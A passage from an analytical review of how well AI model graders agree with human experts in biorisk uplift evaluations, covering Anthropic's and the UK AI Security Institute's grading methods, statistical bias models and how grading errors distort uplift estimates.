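Anthropic didn't express the same doubt about the acquisition-planning trial in the Opus 4 card, although that trial also relied on the same basic method of outside experts applying a rubric by hand. Grading a complete plan is probably harder than grading an answer to one question, because it requires more judgments and an early mistake can affect how much credit the later steps deserve. Averaging over 8 to 10 participants would reduce random grading errors, so the group's score may still be more reliable than a grade for one answer. Having two graders mark each plan separately would show how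 large those errors are.

### Unpublished rubrics and small groups

Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because it considers them sensitive, but it shares its complete assessment with the outside organisations that test its models. Sensitivity is a good reason to keep a detailed rubric private, because a list of the key steps in acquiring a weapon, with the mistakes that would ruin each one, could help an attacker as much as a good answer.

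Anthropic could publish basic facts about the grading without describing any step of the plans. These include how many experts read each plan, whether they knew which group had written it, how often they agreed, how many items the rubric had, and what share of the points came from easy items. Without these facts, a score of 63% could come from a plan that is mostly sound or from one that handles the easy steps well and the difficult ones badly. RAND published its graders' errors even though it withheld two sensitive question sets.

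Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, a separate account of its safety testing, describes the early trials as "small, controlled studies". Anthropic has also called written plans imperfect proxies for real-world work. Its 2024 laboratory pilot found no evidence of uplift but had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, so it can't confirm or contradict the written trials.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that existing evaluations provide only limited information, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating Level 3 protections for Opus 4. These conclusions are consistent because Anthropic's rule was to add protections unless it could rule out the risk, and an imprecise ratio makes a risk harder to rule out.

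The same imprecision is more of a problem when a ratio is used to support weaker protections. For Sonnet 4, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.70 is about 1.2 to 2.5 if the published ± figures are standard deviations, or about 0.9 to 3.0, which includes the 2.8 threshold, if they are already confidence intervals. A modest grading error in the control group's score can also change the ratio a lot, because that score is the denominator. The trial alone would have been a weak basis for treating Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 differently, but Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was less capable.

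None of the system cards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 reports a model grading the same plans as the experts, so they don't allow a direct comparison of the two methods. Deloitte's revised result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that Anthropic could still have a model grade existing plans using the private rubric. Anthropic could then publish the average difference between the model's and experts' scores for each group, and the share of critical failures the model found, without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

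## The UK AI Security Institute: expert rubrics and a statistical test of graders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, has tested more than 30 advanced models, some of them before release. It has described its grading of long biology answers in more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic have, and its researchers have published a statistical method for checking model graders against people. It has not published a figure for how often its own model graders agree with experts on hazardous tasks.

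The institute began with short questions, and in May 2024 it reported that models answered more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral-level training (AISI, 2024). Short questions are a poor test of whether a model could guide someone through an experiment. The institute has also run several trials with human participants, and in December 2024 it published a cheaper substitute for them. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a test in which a model writes full instructions for a laboratory goal and a panel of model graders scores them against a rubric written by domain experts.

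Deloitte's British and American staff helped design the tasks and rubrics, and Deloitte also designed the rubrics for Anthropic's planning trials. The government's tests and Anthropic's therefore both rely partly on one firm's view of what a good answer contains. If they reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the experts were unconnected.

### A rubric that stops at the first failure

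The main score runs from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The grader works upwards and stops at the first unmet requirement, so an early failure blocks credit for anything later, as under the accuracy rubric in OpenAI's 2024 trial. An answer scoring 5 or above counts as "feasible". A lower score means the answer lacks something fundamental and would fail in the laboratory.

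Pencharz and colleagues give the example of two answers that both score 2 because they lack the same component. With that component, one would have scored 3 and the other 8, so a grader that wrongly credited it would overrate the second answer by six points. To distinguish such answers, the graders also give partial credit, treating the same requirements as a flat list in which each is worth one to four points.

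The institute runs the grader ten times on each answer and reports the median score, which removes most random errors. Suppose an answer must meet ten requirements to be feasible, and the grader wrongly fails each requirement 2% of the time. A single run would reject a sound answer about 18% of the time. If the runs err independently, the median of ten would reject it at most about 2% of the time.

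### What the experts found

For each task, the institute randomly picks five answers that the model graders called feasible and has two human experts grade them. The experts therefore spend their limited time on answers where a wrong score would matter most for security. This check can't reveal sound answers that the model graders rejected. Pencharz and colleagues know that such answers exist, because an answer gets a low score if it uses a valid method missing from the rubric. They also report that the model grader sometimes credits information that isn't in the answer and can't check facts.

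The institute's published example is a harmless task, genetically engineering a petunia. The model graders judged 86% of the answers from o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Domain experts then checked a small subset of the answers judged feasible and downgraded more than 70% of them. Often the model graders had accepted a generic term where the rubric required the answer to name a particular component. The experts were following the rubric closely rather than using their own discretion, so the model graders had failed to apply a checklist, a task that RAND's best graders did fairly well.

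A downgraded answer may still have scored 5 or more. If every downgraded answer fell below 5, and the downgrade rate was the same for o1-preview as for the whole subset, o1-preview's 86% would fall to about 26%. The subset is too small to support this correction. If the experts checked the usual five answers, "more than 70%" means they downgraded at least four, and four out of five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99% for the true rate.

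The experts may also have been enforcing a bad requirement. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the component makes the protocol more likely to work. The rubric's writers can delete the requirement if it doesn't, or state that a generic term is wrong if it does. Either change would bring the model grader closer to the experts, so better agreement wouldn't show that the writers had made the right change.

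According to the same note, the automated scores "correlate strongly with expert human grades" after several rounds of changes to rubrics and instructions. The note doesn't give the correlation coefficient or the number of answers. Little of the tuning carries over to a new task. A strong correlation is also compatible with the leniency on the petunia task.

### Later results and a laboratory check

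AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, uses the same feasibility threshold. Two grading models score the protocols, and a set of model judges scores answers to shorter troubleshooting questions. The institute calls validating these graders "a significant focus" of its work. Neither the 2024 method note nor the report's chemistry and biology results include an agreement rate, a kappa or an average error for any hazardous task.

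The institute also tried some of the protocols in a laboratory. This is potentially more informative than comparing graders, because a laboratory result can show that the experts' rubric is wrong and a comparison between graders can't. AISI confirms that "select protocols" proved feasible but doesn't say how many it tried, how it chose them or whether any failed. If it tried only high-scoring protocols, the results don't show whether low-scoring ones might also have worked.

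The grader also affects the report's comparisons with human experts. On biology troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%, a relative lead of almost 90%. AISI doesn't say whether the model judges also marked the experts' answers. If they did, and they scored model-written text five points too high, that would add about 11 percentage points to the relative lead. No plausible bias would explain the whole 39-point gap, but a modest one could matter for the chemistry and biology knowledge questions, where the lead over experts was smaller.

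In one direct measure of uplift, non-experts who used advanced models to write virology protocols had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the 95% level). This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the other group would have. The report doesn't state who graded the protocols, so it is unclear whether feasibility was judged by experts or by a model.

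The institute has also worked with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's (2024) report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a section on metrics and automated grading in the British institute's tests of how well safeguards hold up under attack. A grader can often tell whether a model complied with a request without knowing whether the model's instructions would work, so agreement on compliance wouldn't validate a grader of laboratory protocols.

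### The grader as a term in an equation

In July 2025 the institute's researchers proposed a general way to test model graders. AISI's summary for non-specialists, *LLM judges on trial*, recommends checking a grader on the specific task it will be used for. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the full method, which treats each score as the outcome of several influences, including the quality of the answer and the grader's tendencies, and estimates these influences together.

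The simplest version has one expert and one model grader. It assumes that quality lies on a hidden continuous scale, which boundaries divide into the scores that graders give:

$$\phi_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_i, \qquad \ln\frac{P(\text{score}_i \le j)}{P(\text{score}_i > j)} = c_j - \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the position of score $i$ on the hidden scale, and $c_j$ is the boundary between scores $j$ and $j+1$. $X_i$ is +1 if the model gave the score and −1 if the expert did, so $\beta_0$ is the average position across the two graders and $\beta_1$ is half the difference between them. The model grader is more lenient than the expert if $\beta_1$ is positive and stricter if it is negative.

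In the paper's first example, which uses simulated data, a researcher and a model grader each score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. Dubois and colleagues fit the equation with and without the grader term, and the version with the term better predicts scores left out of the fitting. The estimated difference between the graders, $2\beta_1$, is negative, and its 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the assumptions) excludes zero. The model grader is therefore stricter than the researcher.

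The paper plots the size of this difference without printing it, but it does list boundaries estimated from a slightly larger version of the equation. The boundary between 6 and 7 is at 3.11. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 3 and $\beta_1$ is −0.5. The expert's scores then centre on 3.5 and the model's on 2.5, and the chance of a score of 7 or more is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3.5-3.11)}} \approx 60\% \quad\text{for the expert,}\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.5-3.11)}} \approx 35\% \quad\text{for the model.}$$

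The same strictness has different effects at different points on the scale. In the paper's list, a score of 6 covers 1.82 units of the hidden scale and a score of 9 covers 0.62. A grader who is one unit stricter than the expert will often still give a 6 where the expert gave a 6, but will usually give an 8 or lower where the expert gave a 9. Normalized mean absolute error does not reflect this difference because it counts every point as equal.

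Dubois and colleagues suggest treating the graders as practically equivalent if the whole credible interval for the grader coefficient, $\beta_1$, lies between −0.18 and 0.18, a range adapted from a common convention for effect sizes. This range is wide for a safety threshold. Because $\beta_1$ is half the difference between the graders, at a value of 0.18 an answer on the pass/fail boundary would pass 54.5% of the time with the model grader and 45.5% with the expert.

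It also needs more data than the example has. By a standard sample-size formula for ordered scores, 100 answers graded by both graders would give an interval of roughly ±0.24 around $\beta_1$, which is too wide to fit inside the range even if the two graders were identical. It would take at least about 180 answers, or over 700 if the range is meant for the full difference. The institute's routine check covers five answers per task.

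### Favouritism towards one source of answers

The second example adds a term for the model that wrote the answer. The 100 answers now come from two models, A and B, which each answered the same 50 questions. The grader is still stricter than the researcher, but it is equally strict towards both models, so A still scores higher than B.

A grader may not be equally strict with every model. One built on model A, for example, might score A's answers more generously. The third example therefore adds a second model grader, from B's family, and fits a separate term for each combination of grader and answering model. The term for model A's answers is positive for grader A and negative for grader B, which suggests that each favours its own family. Some of the credible intervals overlap, though, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data.

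They look for favouritism in the gap between grader A's terms for the two models. It would be safer to subtract the expert's gap as well:

$$\text{favouritism} = (\phi_{gA} - \phi_{gB}) - (\phi_{eA} - \phi_{eB})$$

where $g$ is the model grader and $e$ the expert. If the grader places A's answers 1.2 units above B's and the expert places them 0.7 above, the favouritism is 0.5. The other 0.7 is a difference in quality that the expert also sees. The paper's equation has a separate term for that difference, but nothing forces the combination terms to average zero, so some of the real quality gap can end up in them.

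An uplift study could estimate differential grading error with the same calculation, using AI-assisted answers in place of A and baseline answers in place of B. This would require only expert and model scores for both groups of answers. None of the comparisons from RAND, OpenAI or Anthropic provides such an estimate.

### Strict individuals and hard questions

Experts also differ from one another. With three human graders and three model graders, Dubois and colleagues give each grader a separate term and assume that the terms cluster around one average for people and another for models. The estimate for a grader with few scores is pulled towards the group's average, so one odd mark doesn't make that grader look like an outlier. In the simulated data, the humans give higher scores as a group. A developer could use the individual terms to find the model grader closest to the experts, or an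 unusually harsh expert. Two experts per answer, as in the institute's own checks, would give little information about how much experts vary in general.

Another version has four questions, which the two models answer 25 times each. Terms for each question show which ones are hard, and terms for each combination of grader and question show whether a grader is unusually lenient on a particular question. The petunia task would probably stand out in this analysis if the institute's graders were more accurate on the other tasks. The institute would have to model the verdict on each rubric requirement separately to trace the problem to the unnamed component, since the total score doesn't show which requirement caused the disagreement.

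This version also addresses a weakness of the usual agreement measures, which mix random disagreement with consistent differences in strictness. In the example, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several graders and ordered scores, is below zero, which would normally suggest that the graders are useless. Dubois and colleagues then remove each grader's estimated strictness, simulate the scores again and recalculate alpha. It rises substantially, which means that the graders mostly agreed about which answers were better but used different parts of the scale, a difference that recalibration could fix. If alpha had stayed low, the developer would need a different grader or a clearer rubric.

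For graders who choose between two answers, the paper adds a term for the difference in length, whose strength can vary by grader. The chemists in the Surge AI trial chose the longer answer 72% of the time, perhaps because longer answers contain more useful detail, so a model grader that favours length isn't necessarily biased. It is more informative to compare how strongly the model grader and the experts favour length on the same pairs.

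### Limits of the framework

The equation treats the expert and the model grader symmetrically, so it can't show which is right. Swapping the labels +1 and −1 would only reverse the sign of the estimate, and a "lenient" model grader would become a "strict" expert. Dubois and colleagues treat human scores as a form of ground truth, an assumption about the experts that can't be tested with their scores alone. In the petunia task, the framework would have measured the model grader's leniency about the component, but only an experiment could show whether naming the component mattered. The institute's laboratory results could provide that evidence for some protocols.

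The grader term is an average, so, like normalized mean absolute error, it can hide rare critical errors. Unless those errors are concentrated in one model's answers or on one question, the equation treats them as noise, and a developer would still need planted errors to find them.

The framework has so far been demonstrated only on simulated scores, in *Skewed Score* and in *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper that appears to be a later version and adds ways to correct for the biases it estimates. Simulations are a good way to show that the method recovers a known bias, but they don't show how large real graders' biases are on chemical or biological tasks.

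To find out, the institute would need answers graded by both experts and models, but its current validation sample is unsuitable because experts see only answers that the model graders have already passed. Some answers pass because the grader happened to score them too high, so even a grader with no overall bias would look lenient in that sample. The sample does show how many of the passes experts agree with, which is what the institute most wants to know. Estimating the grader's general leniency would require experts to mark a random selection of all the answers, including the rejected ones.

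## Evidence from harmless biology: which answers graders disagree on

Developers and institutes that test models on hazardous tasks rarely release the answers, rubrics or individual scores, so outsiders can't see which answers a model grader gets wrong. Researchers who study ordinary biology can publish all three. For example, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) released the tasks, graders and reference solutions for 15 DNA design problems in *BenchBench-Cloning*. Harmless answers are also easier to collect. Anthropic's planning trial had 8 to 10 participants per group, while schools can supply hundreds of answers to one question, enough to compare graders separately on good, average and bad answers.

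### Partly right answers

Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, made this comparison with two questions from school biology. High-school students explained why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder, and one rubric of ten yes/no criteria covered both questions. The expert who had written the rubric scored the answers of 152 students, and the researchers treated those scores as correct. A second expert and four language models then scored the same answers. Three of the models were large: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. The fourth was much smaller, and the researchers had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on graded answers from 669 other students. Each large model received ten graded examples per criterion and judged each criterion three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

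The table gives the average number of criteria, out of ten, on which each grader disagreed with the first expert. In each cell, the smoking question comes first and the anaemia question second.

| Criteria met | Second expert | Fine-tuned model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 1.10 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.80 / 5.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 / 0.45 | 1.33 / 0.64 | 2.45 / 1.43 | 2.09 / 0.71 | 1.27 / 4.38 |
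| 6 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 1.29 | 2.96 / 2.61 | 2.43 / 2.78 | 1.61 / 4.06 |
| 9 | 0 / 0.25 | 1.17 / 1.12 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.50 / 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 1.18 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.18 / 0 | 0.09 / 2.18 |

The GPT models graded complete answers almost perfectly and made about one error or fewer on answers that met no criteria. On answers that met four to seven criteria, they typically made between two and three errors, and GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o. The second expert disagreed with the first on less than one criterion, on average, however many criteria the answer met.

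A grader can err in both directions on a partly right answer, but that explains little of the increase in errors on such answers. On the smoking question, GPT-5.2 wrongly credited about 11% of the criteria in answers that met none, and wrongly rejected about 1% in answers that met all ten. At those rates, it would make about 0.5 errors on an answer that met six criteria, but it made 2.96. The criteria must have been harder to judge in partly right answers, perhaps because students mentioned the right ideas without connecting them properly. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes a similar weakness in model graders, which relied on surface overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors of context.

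The top and bottom rows give some indication of whether the graders were too generous or too strict, which Gurin Schleifer and colleagues didn't examine, because a grader can only overrate an answer that meets no criteria and only underrate one that meets all ten. GPT-5.2 overrated the worst answers by about one point and barely underrated the best. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built on Brazilian university entrance exams, found the same tendency towards generosity across 200 rubric decisions. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the decisions, and the model grader agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. The model's most common error was to credit something that the reviewers had rejected.

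Answers that met nine criteria are the most relevant to critical errors, because each has exactly one gap. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues say the GPT models performed very well on these answers, since they averaged less than one error per answer. But if GPT-5.2 rejected valid criteria as rarely here as it did in complete answers, nearly all of its errors came from crediting the one unmet criterion, and it would have missed the gap in roughly 60% to 70% of these answers. The estimate is rough, because the averages appear to come from only about two dozen answers, but it is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's miss rate of about 50% for planted chemistry mistakes.

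This is a problem for the paper's suggestion to let a model grade every answer first and send people only those it gives middling scores. In an uplift study, the model might give nine or ten points to an answer with one fatal gap, and no expert would then see it.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of the large models on smoking and by far the least accurate on anaemia, where it gave more than five points to answers that deserved none. The researchers used instructions written for GPT-4o in an earlier study, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage, but this doesn't explain why it did badly on only one question. The two questions shared a rubric and called for the same kind of explanation. Validating a grader on one hazardous task therefore gives only weak evidence of its accuracy on another, even a closely related one.

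The weakness on partly right answers probably carries over to hazardous protocols, although the size of these errors may not, because those protocols are longer and often depend on exact values. Most answers in uplift trials are partly right. In Anthropic's planning and protocol trials, the groups' average scores ranged from about 25% to 67%. The fine-tuned model never averaged more than 1.5 errors at any level, but this remedy is harder to transfer because the model learned from 669 graded answers to each question, while the UK AI Security Institute's experts check five per task. Adding examples to the instructions helped less. With two examples, GPT-4o made three or more errors on middling answers, and its results improved little after about six examples.

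Experts grading hazardous work may also agree with each other less than these two did, who had graded answers together in an earlier study and went over the rubric again before this one.

### Averages that match

Many studies compare only average scores. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to repair mistakes in written biology protocols, then turns the protocols into instructions for laboratory machines and people. To test the repairs, the researchers planted one error in each of 2,000 harmless protocols and gave them to ten systems, including two versions of their own. They also used 259 protocols in which student teams had made real mistakes. Two model graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each repair with a reference correction. A repair scored 2 if it fully resolved the error, 1 if it had a minor flaw, and 0 if the error remained or the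 repair introduced a serious new one. The researchers averaged the two grades and converted them to a scale of 0 to 100.

Eight biologists with three to five years' experience then rescored 30% of the outputs. Two of them scored each output independently, without knowing which system had produced it or how the model graders had scored it. Across four kinds of output, including the repairs, the experts' average score differed from the model graders' by between −1.6 and +1.8 points.

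The blinding and sample size make this a careful check, but graders can have matching averages and still disagree about individual repairs. The scores below are invented.

| Repair | Expert's score | Model grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Each grader awards 6 of 12 points, so their averages are the same, but they agree on only two of the six repairs. The model grader gives full marks to repair E, which leaves the error in place.

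Random errors of this kind almost always cancel in a large sample. If the experts' sample covered all ten systems, it included about 6,000 repairs of planted errors. A model grader that was typically off by 40 points on each repair, in random directions, would miss the overall average by only about half a point. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence that their model graders weren't much too lenient or too strict overall. They don't report agreement on single outputs, either between the experts and the model graders or between the two experts, although they collected the scores needed to calculate both.

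Before it learned from past corrections, LabCompiler averaged 46.9 on the planted errors, compared with 46.8 for a coding agent and 45.4 for the best model working alone. Even a 1.8-point bias towards one of these systems could change their order.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) contains an example of errors that cancel. A person relabelled 521 citation details that a model had sorted into three categories, and their labels matched for 80.4% of the details. Replacing the model's labels with the person's changed the study's overall accuracy figure by less than 0.2 percentage points. The model put 98 details in one of the categories and the person put 97 in it, but only 69 details were in both groups.

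*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) reports agreement on both single answers and averages for a harmless chemistry task. Ten models planned simulated experiments to identify which of 20 reaction mechanisms was at work. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the models' written explanations, six from each model, on whether the proposed experiment would distinguish between the leading hypotheses and on whether the model predicted specific results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same explanations, but neither model's scores counted for its own work. The table gives rank correlations.

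| Quality and graders | Single answers | Averages per model |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment: expert with expert | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Experiment: each expert with the model graders | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.58 and 0.82 |
| Prediction: expert with expert | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Prediction: each expert with the model graders | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.86 and 0.92 |

On the choice of experiment, the experts agreed with each other more than with the model graders when scoring single answers. When scores were averaged for each model, the model graders appeared to agree with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. These averages cover only ten models, and the confidence interval for the experts' correlation of 0.60 with each other runs from −0.26 to 0.91. The difference between single answers and averages is clearer for the two model graders, which scored a larger set of 400 explanations. Their correlation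 with each other on the choice of experiment was 0.98 for averages and 0.55 for single answers.

The experts confirmed most of the model graders' clearest verdicts. Both model graders gave full marks to 21 of the proposed experiments, and each expert gave those an average of 1.95 out of 2. There is little evidence about low scores, because both model graders gave the same answer a zero only three times, all for predictions.

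An average may be enough to compare two models or two groups of participants, provided the errors don't favour either, but not to decide whether anyone produced a workable plan, which depends on single answers. LabCompiler's model graders could also consult the right correction, an advantage that graders of hazardous protocols may lack. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a grader and one of the ten systems, and it averaged only 34 out of 100 when it repaired the planted errors itself. It would probably have been a much worse grader without the reference correction.

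### Correct steps in research protocols

*From Intention To Implementation* (December 2024) is the oldest of these studies. Its experts agreed with one another most about correctness, the quality on which they accepted the fewest of GPT-4o's verdicts. The table compares this result with those for the other qualities they reviewed.

| Quality | GPT-4o's verdicts that experts accepted | Agreement between experts (Fleiss' kappa) |
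|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 91.1% | 0.66 |
| Level of detail | 88.9% | 0.92 |
| Structure | 75.9% | 0.90 |
| Logical order | 75.0% | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 71.3% | 0.95 |

GPT-4o's 91.1% for completeness is less impressive than it looks, because the experts agreed least about whether its verdicts on completeness were right. Three experts also scored the 18 protocols themselves, but the researchers excluded completeness from that scoring. They considered it too subjective because scientists can design different experiments that are equally valid.

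In that scoring, the experts gave the protocols 0.85 for correctness, which probably means they considered about 85% of the steps correct. A grader that called every step correct without reading it would then have matched them about 85% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the experts may have rejected some of its correct verdicts for bad reasoning. The study also doesn't report what share of the wrong steps GPT-4o caught.

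GPT-4o's reasons may also have influenced the experts who read them. Kappa on correctness was 0.95 when experts reviewed its verdicts and 0.85 when they judged the steps themselves, though the two tasks differ. If experts check preliminary scores from AI systems, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, they may agree with one another partly because they accept the same AI mistakes.

The choice of model grader affected the scores more than the ranking. In a wider test with eight research objectives, GPT-4o scored the system's protocols at 0.94 for correctness and o3-mini scored them at 0.82. All four model graders still placed the system ahead of its three competitors overall.

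These percentages are weak evidence about current graders or laboratory work, because GPT-4o is an old model and the protocols involved only data analysis. The contrast between completeness and correctness is more likely to apply to both, since a grader can find a step in the text without knowing whether it is right.

### When one missing part decides the outcome

Current models often fail harmless biology tasks despite getting nearly everything right. In one task from Sivakumar and colleagues, a model had to design a set of five related DNA constructs for an experiment. Eight AI systems submitted 39 sets, and 38 contained four correct constructs with a workable plan for building them. None included the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation of the experiment's result. These sets would score 80% on a rubric with one point per construct, but they all failed under the benchmark's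 rules.

Several systems mentioned the other explanation in their answers but did not include the control that would test it, so a keyword rubric could have given them credit for mentioning it.

For 50 other tasks, Sivakumar and colleagues didn't have to choose between expert and model graders, because they ran each protocol in software that simulates the reactions and passed it only if it produced exactly the specified DNA. A protocol could pass even if its method differed from the reference solution. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the time. Experts and model graders could score the same protocols without seeing the simulator's results, which would show how often each approves a protocol that fails. This test would cover only the rules built into the simulator, so it wouldn't measure how well either grader judges the practical skill that laboratory work also requires.

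## How grading errors change an uplift estimate

The studies of harmless biology measure how often graders disagree about individual answers, but uplift is a difference in scores between two groups of answers. Grading errors can shrink that difference, inflate it or create one where none exists, depending on which answers the grader gets wrong. The effect is easiest to calculate when every answer either passes or fails.

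### Equal errors in both groups

Take the expert's verdict as true, and let $p$ be the share of a group's answers that deserve to pass. The model grader passes a share $s$ of the good answers and a share $f$ of the bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of

$$r = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for the AI-assisted group (A) and the baseline group (B), the first $f$ cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

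$$r_A - r_B = (s-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

Suppose 10% of baseline answers and 30% of AI-assisted answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The grader therefore passes $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 27\%$ of baseline answers and $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 41\%$ of AI-assisted answers. The measured difference is 14 percentage points instead of the true 20, because grading errors multiply the true difference by $s - f = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$.

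The ratio shrinks more, from 3 to about 1.5, because 18 of the baseline group's 27 points are wrong passes. If a grader never passed a bad answer, the ratio would stay at 3 however many good answers it rejected. Wrong passes are therefore the main danger for a developer that sets its thresholds as ratios.

A smaller difference is also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a trial needs about 60 participants per group if the rates are 10% and 30%, but about 175 if they are 27% and 41%. Grading errors that occur at the same rates in both groups can therefore prevent a trial of ordinary size from detecting a real uplift.

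### Larger errors in one group

Differential grading error adds a second term. If the grader is equally good at recognising good answers in both groups but passes different shares of the bad ones, the reported difference is

$$r_A - r_B = (s-f_B)(p_A-p_B) + (f_A-f_B)(1-p_A)$$

The second term can be large even when there is no uplift. It is largest when few AI-assisted answers are good, which is normal in uplift studies because the tasks are hard. When only 10% of answers are good, a ten-point increase in $f$ raises the reported pass rate by nine points, while the same increase in $s$ raises it by one.

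In the table, $s$ is 0.9 in both groups and $f$ is 0.2 in the baseline group. The rows differ only in how the grader treats bad AI-assisted answers. The last column shows the grader's rate of agreement with experts across all answers, assuming the groups are the same size.

| Bad AI-assisted answers passed | True rates (B, A) | Reported rates (B, A) | True difference | Reported difference | Agreement rate |
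|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10%, 30% | 27%, 41% | 20 | 14 | 82% |
| 35% | 10%, 30% | 27%, 51.5% | 20 | 24.5 | 77% |
| 35% | 10%, 10% | 27%, 40.5% | 0 | 13.5 | 74% |
| 0% | 10%, 30% | 27%, 27% | 20 | 0 | 89% |

With no true uplift, the grader in the third row still produces an estimate of 13.5 points, nearly the same as the first grader's estimate for a true uplift of 20. The grader in the last row misses the whole uplift, even though it has the highest agreement rate of the four. A developer could produce such a grader by tuning it only on text written by models, so that it grades that text strictly but still grades what people write from search results leniently. An agreement rate that combines both groups does not reveal these errors in the uplift estimate.

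### Do length and fluency cause unequal errors?

Dubois and colleagues cite earlier work in which model graders gave higher scores to longer answers regardless of quality, to machine-written text over human writing, and to their own output. Other studies they cite found biases toward certain writing styles and keywords. All of these biases would tend to raise the scores of AI-assisted answers. Graders' bias toward their own output is a particular risk when a developer tests a model with a grader built on the same model, since the AI-assisted answers will contain much of that model's text.

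The evidence from biology and chemistry is indirect. AI-assisted answers in OpenAI's 2024 trial tended to be longer, and both of Kaunismaa and colleagues' graders favoured longer answers, but so did their chemists. None of these studies reports whether the model grader is more likely to pass a bad answer when it is long.

The bias wouldn't need to be extreme. For $f$ to rise from 0.20 to 0.35, the odds of passing a bad answer have to be about 2.2 times as high when the answer is AI-assisted. A researcher could test for this with existing data by comparing how often the model grader passed long and short answers that experts had failed. Shortening the AI-assisted answers would be a worse approach, because it might remove correct content.

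A grader can also make unequal errors without favouring either group. If it misses each critical error half the time, roughly as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with planted chemistry mistakes, and its misses are independent, then a plan with one critical error passes half the time and a plan with three passes one time in eight. If every baseline plan has three critical errors and every AI-assisted plan has one, the grader reports success rates of 12.5% and 50%, even though none of the plans would work. The false uplift arises entirely because the AI-assisted plans have fewer errors to catch.

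This problem should grow as models improve. Such a grader would often pass a plan with one or two critical errors, but almost never one with six or seven, which is about the average Anthropic's graders counted in plans written with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Averaging points or failing the plan

The same missed errors have a different effect if graders add up points. Suppose each critical error in the last example takes one point off a ten-point score. The baseline plans should score 7 and the AI-assisted plans 9, but the grader gives them 8.5 and 9.5 on average, so the measured gain is one point instead of two. Adding up points makes the result less sensitive to a missed error, but it doesn't measure whether anyone produced a workable plan.

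Even with perfect grading, the two scoring rules can give different uplift estimates. For example, a plan might have ten independent steps, all of which must be right. If participants get each step right 70% of the time without a model and 80% with one, the average score rises from 70% to 80%, a ratio of 1.14. The share of plans with every step right rises from 2.8% to 10.7%, a ratio of 3.8.

The average score can instead overstate uplift when one step is decisive. Suppose a model raises success on nine ordinary steps from 60% to 90%, but participants in both groups get the tenth right only 5% of the time, and a mistake in the tenth ruins the plan. The average score rises from 54.5% to 81.5%, but no more than 5% of the plans in either group can work. A report that gives only the average can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

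In one of their model answers for developers, McCaslin and colleagues include a scoring rule that falls between these two. Each correct step earns a point. A step earns nothing if it contains a critical error or lacks the detail needed to carry it out, but the other steps still count.

### Correcting the estimate with an expert subsample

If $s$ and $f$ are known, the first formula can be solved for the true pass rate:

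$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

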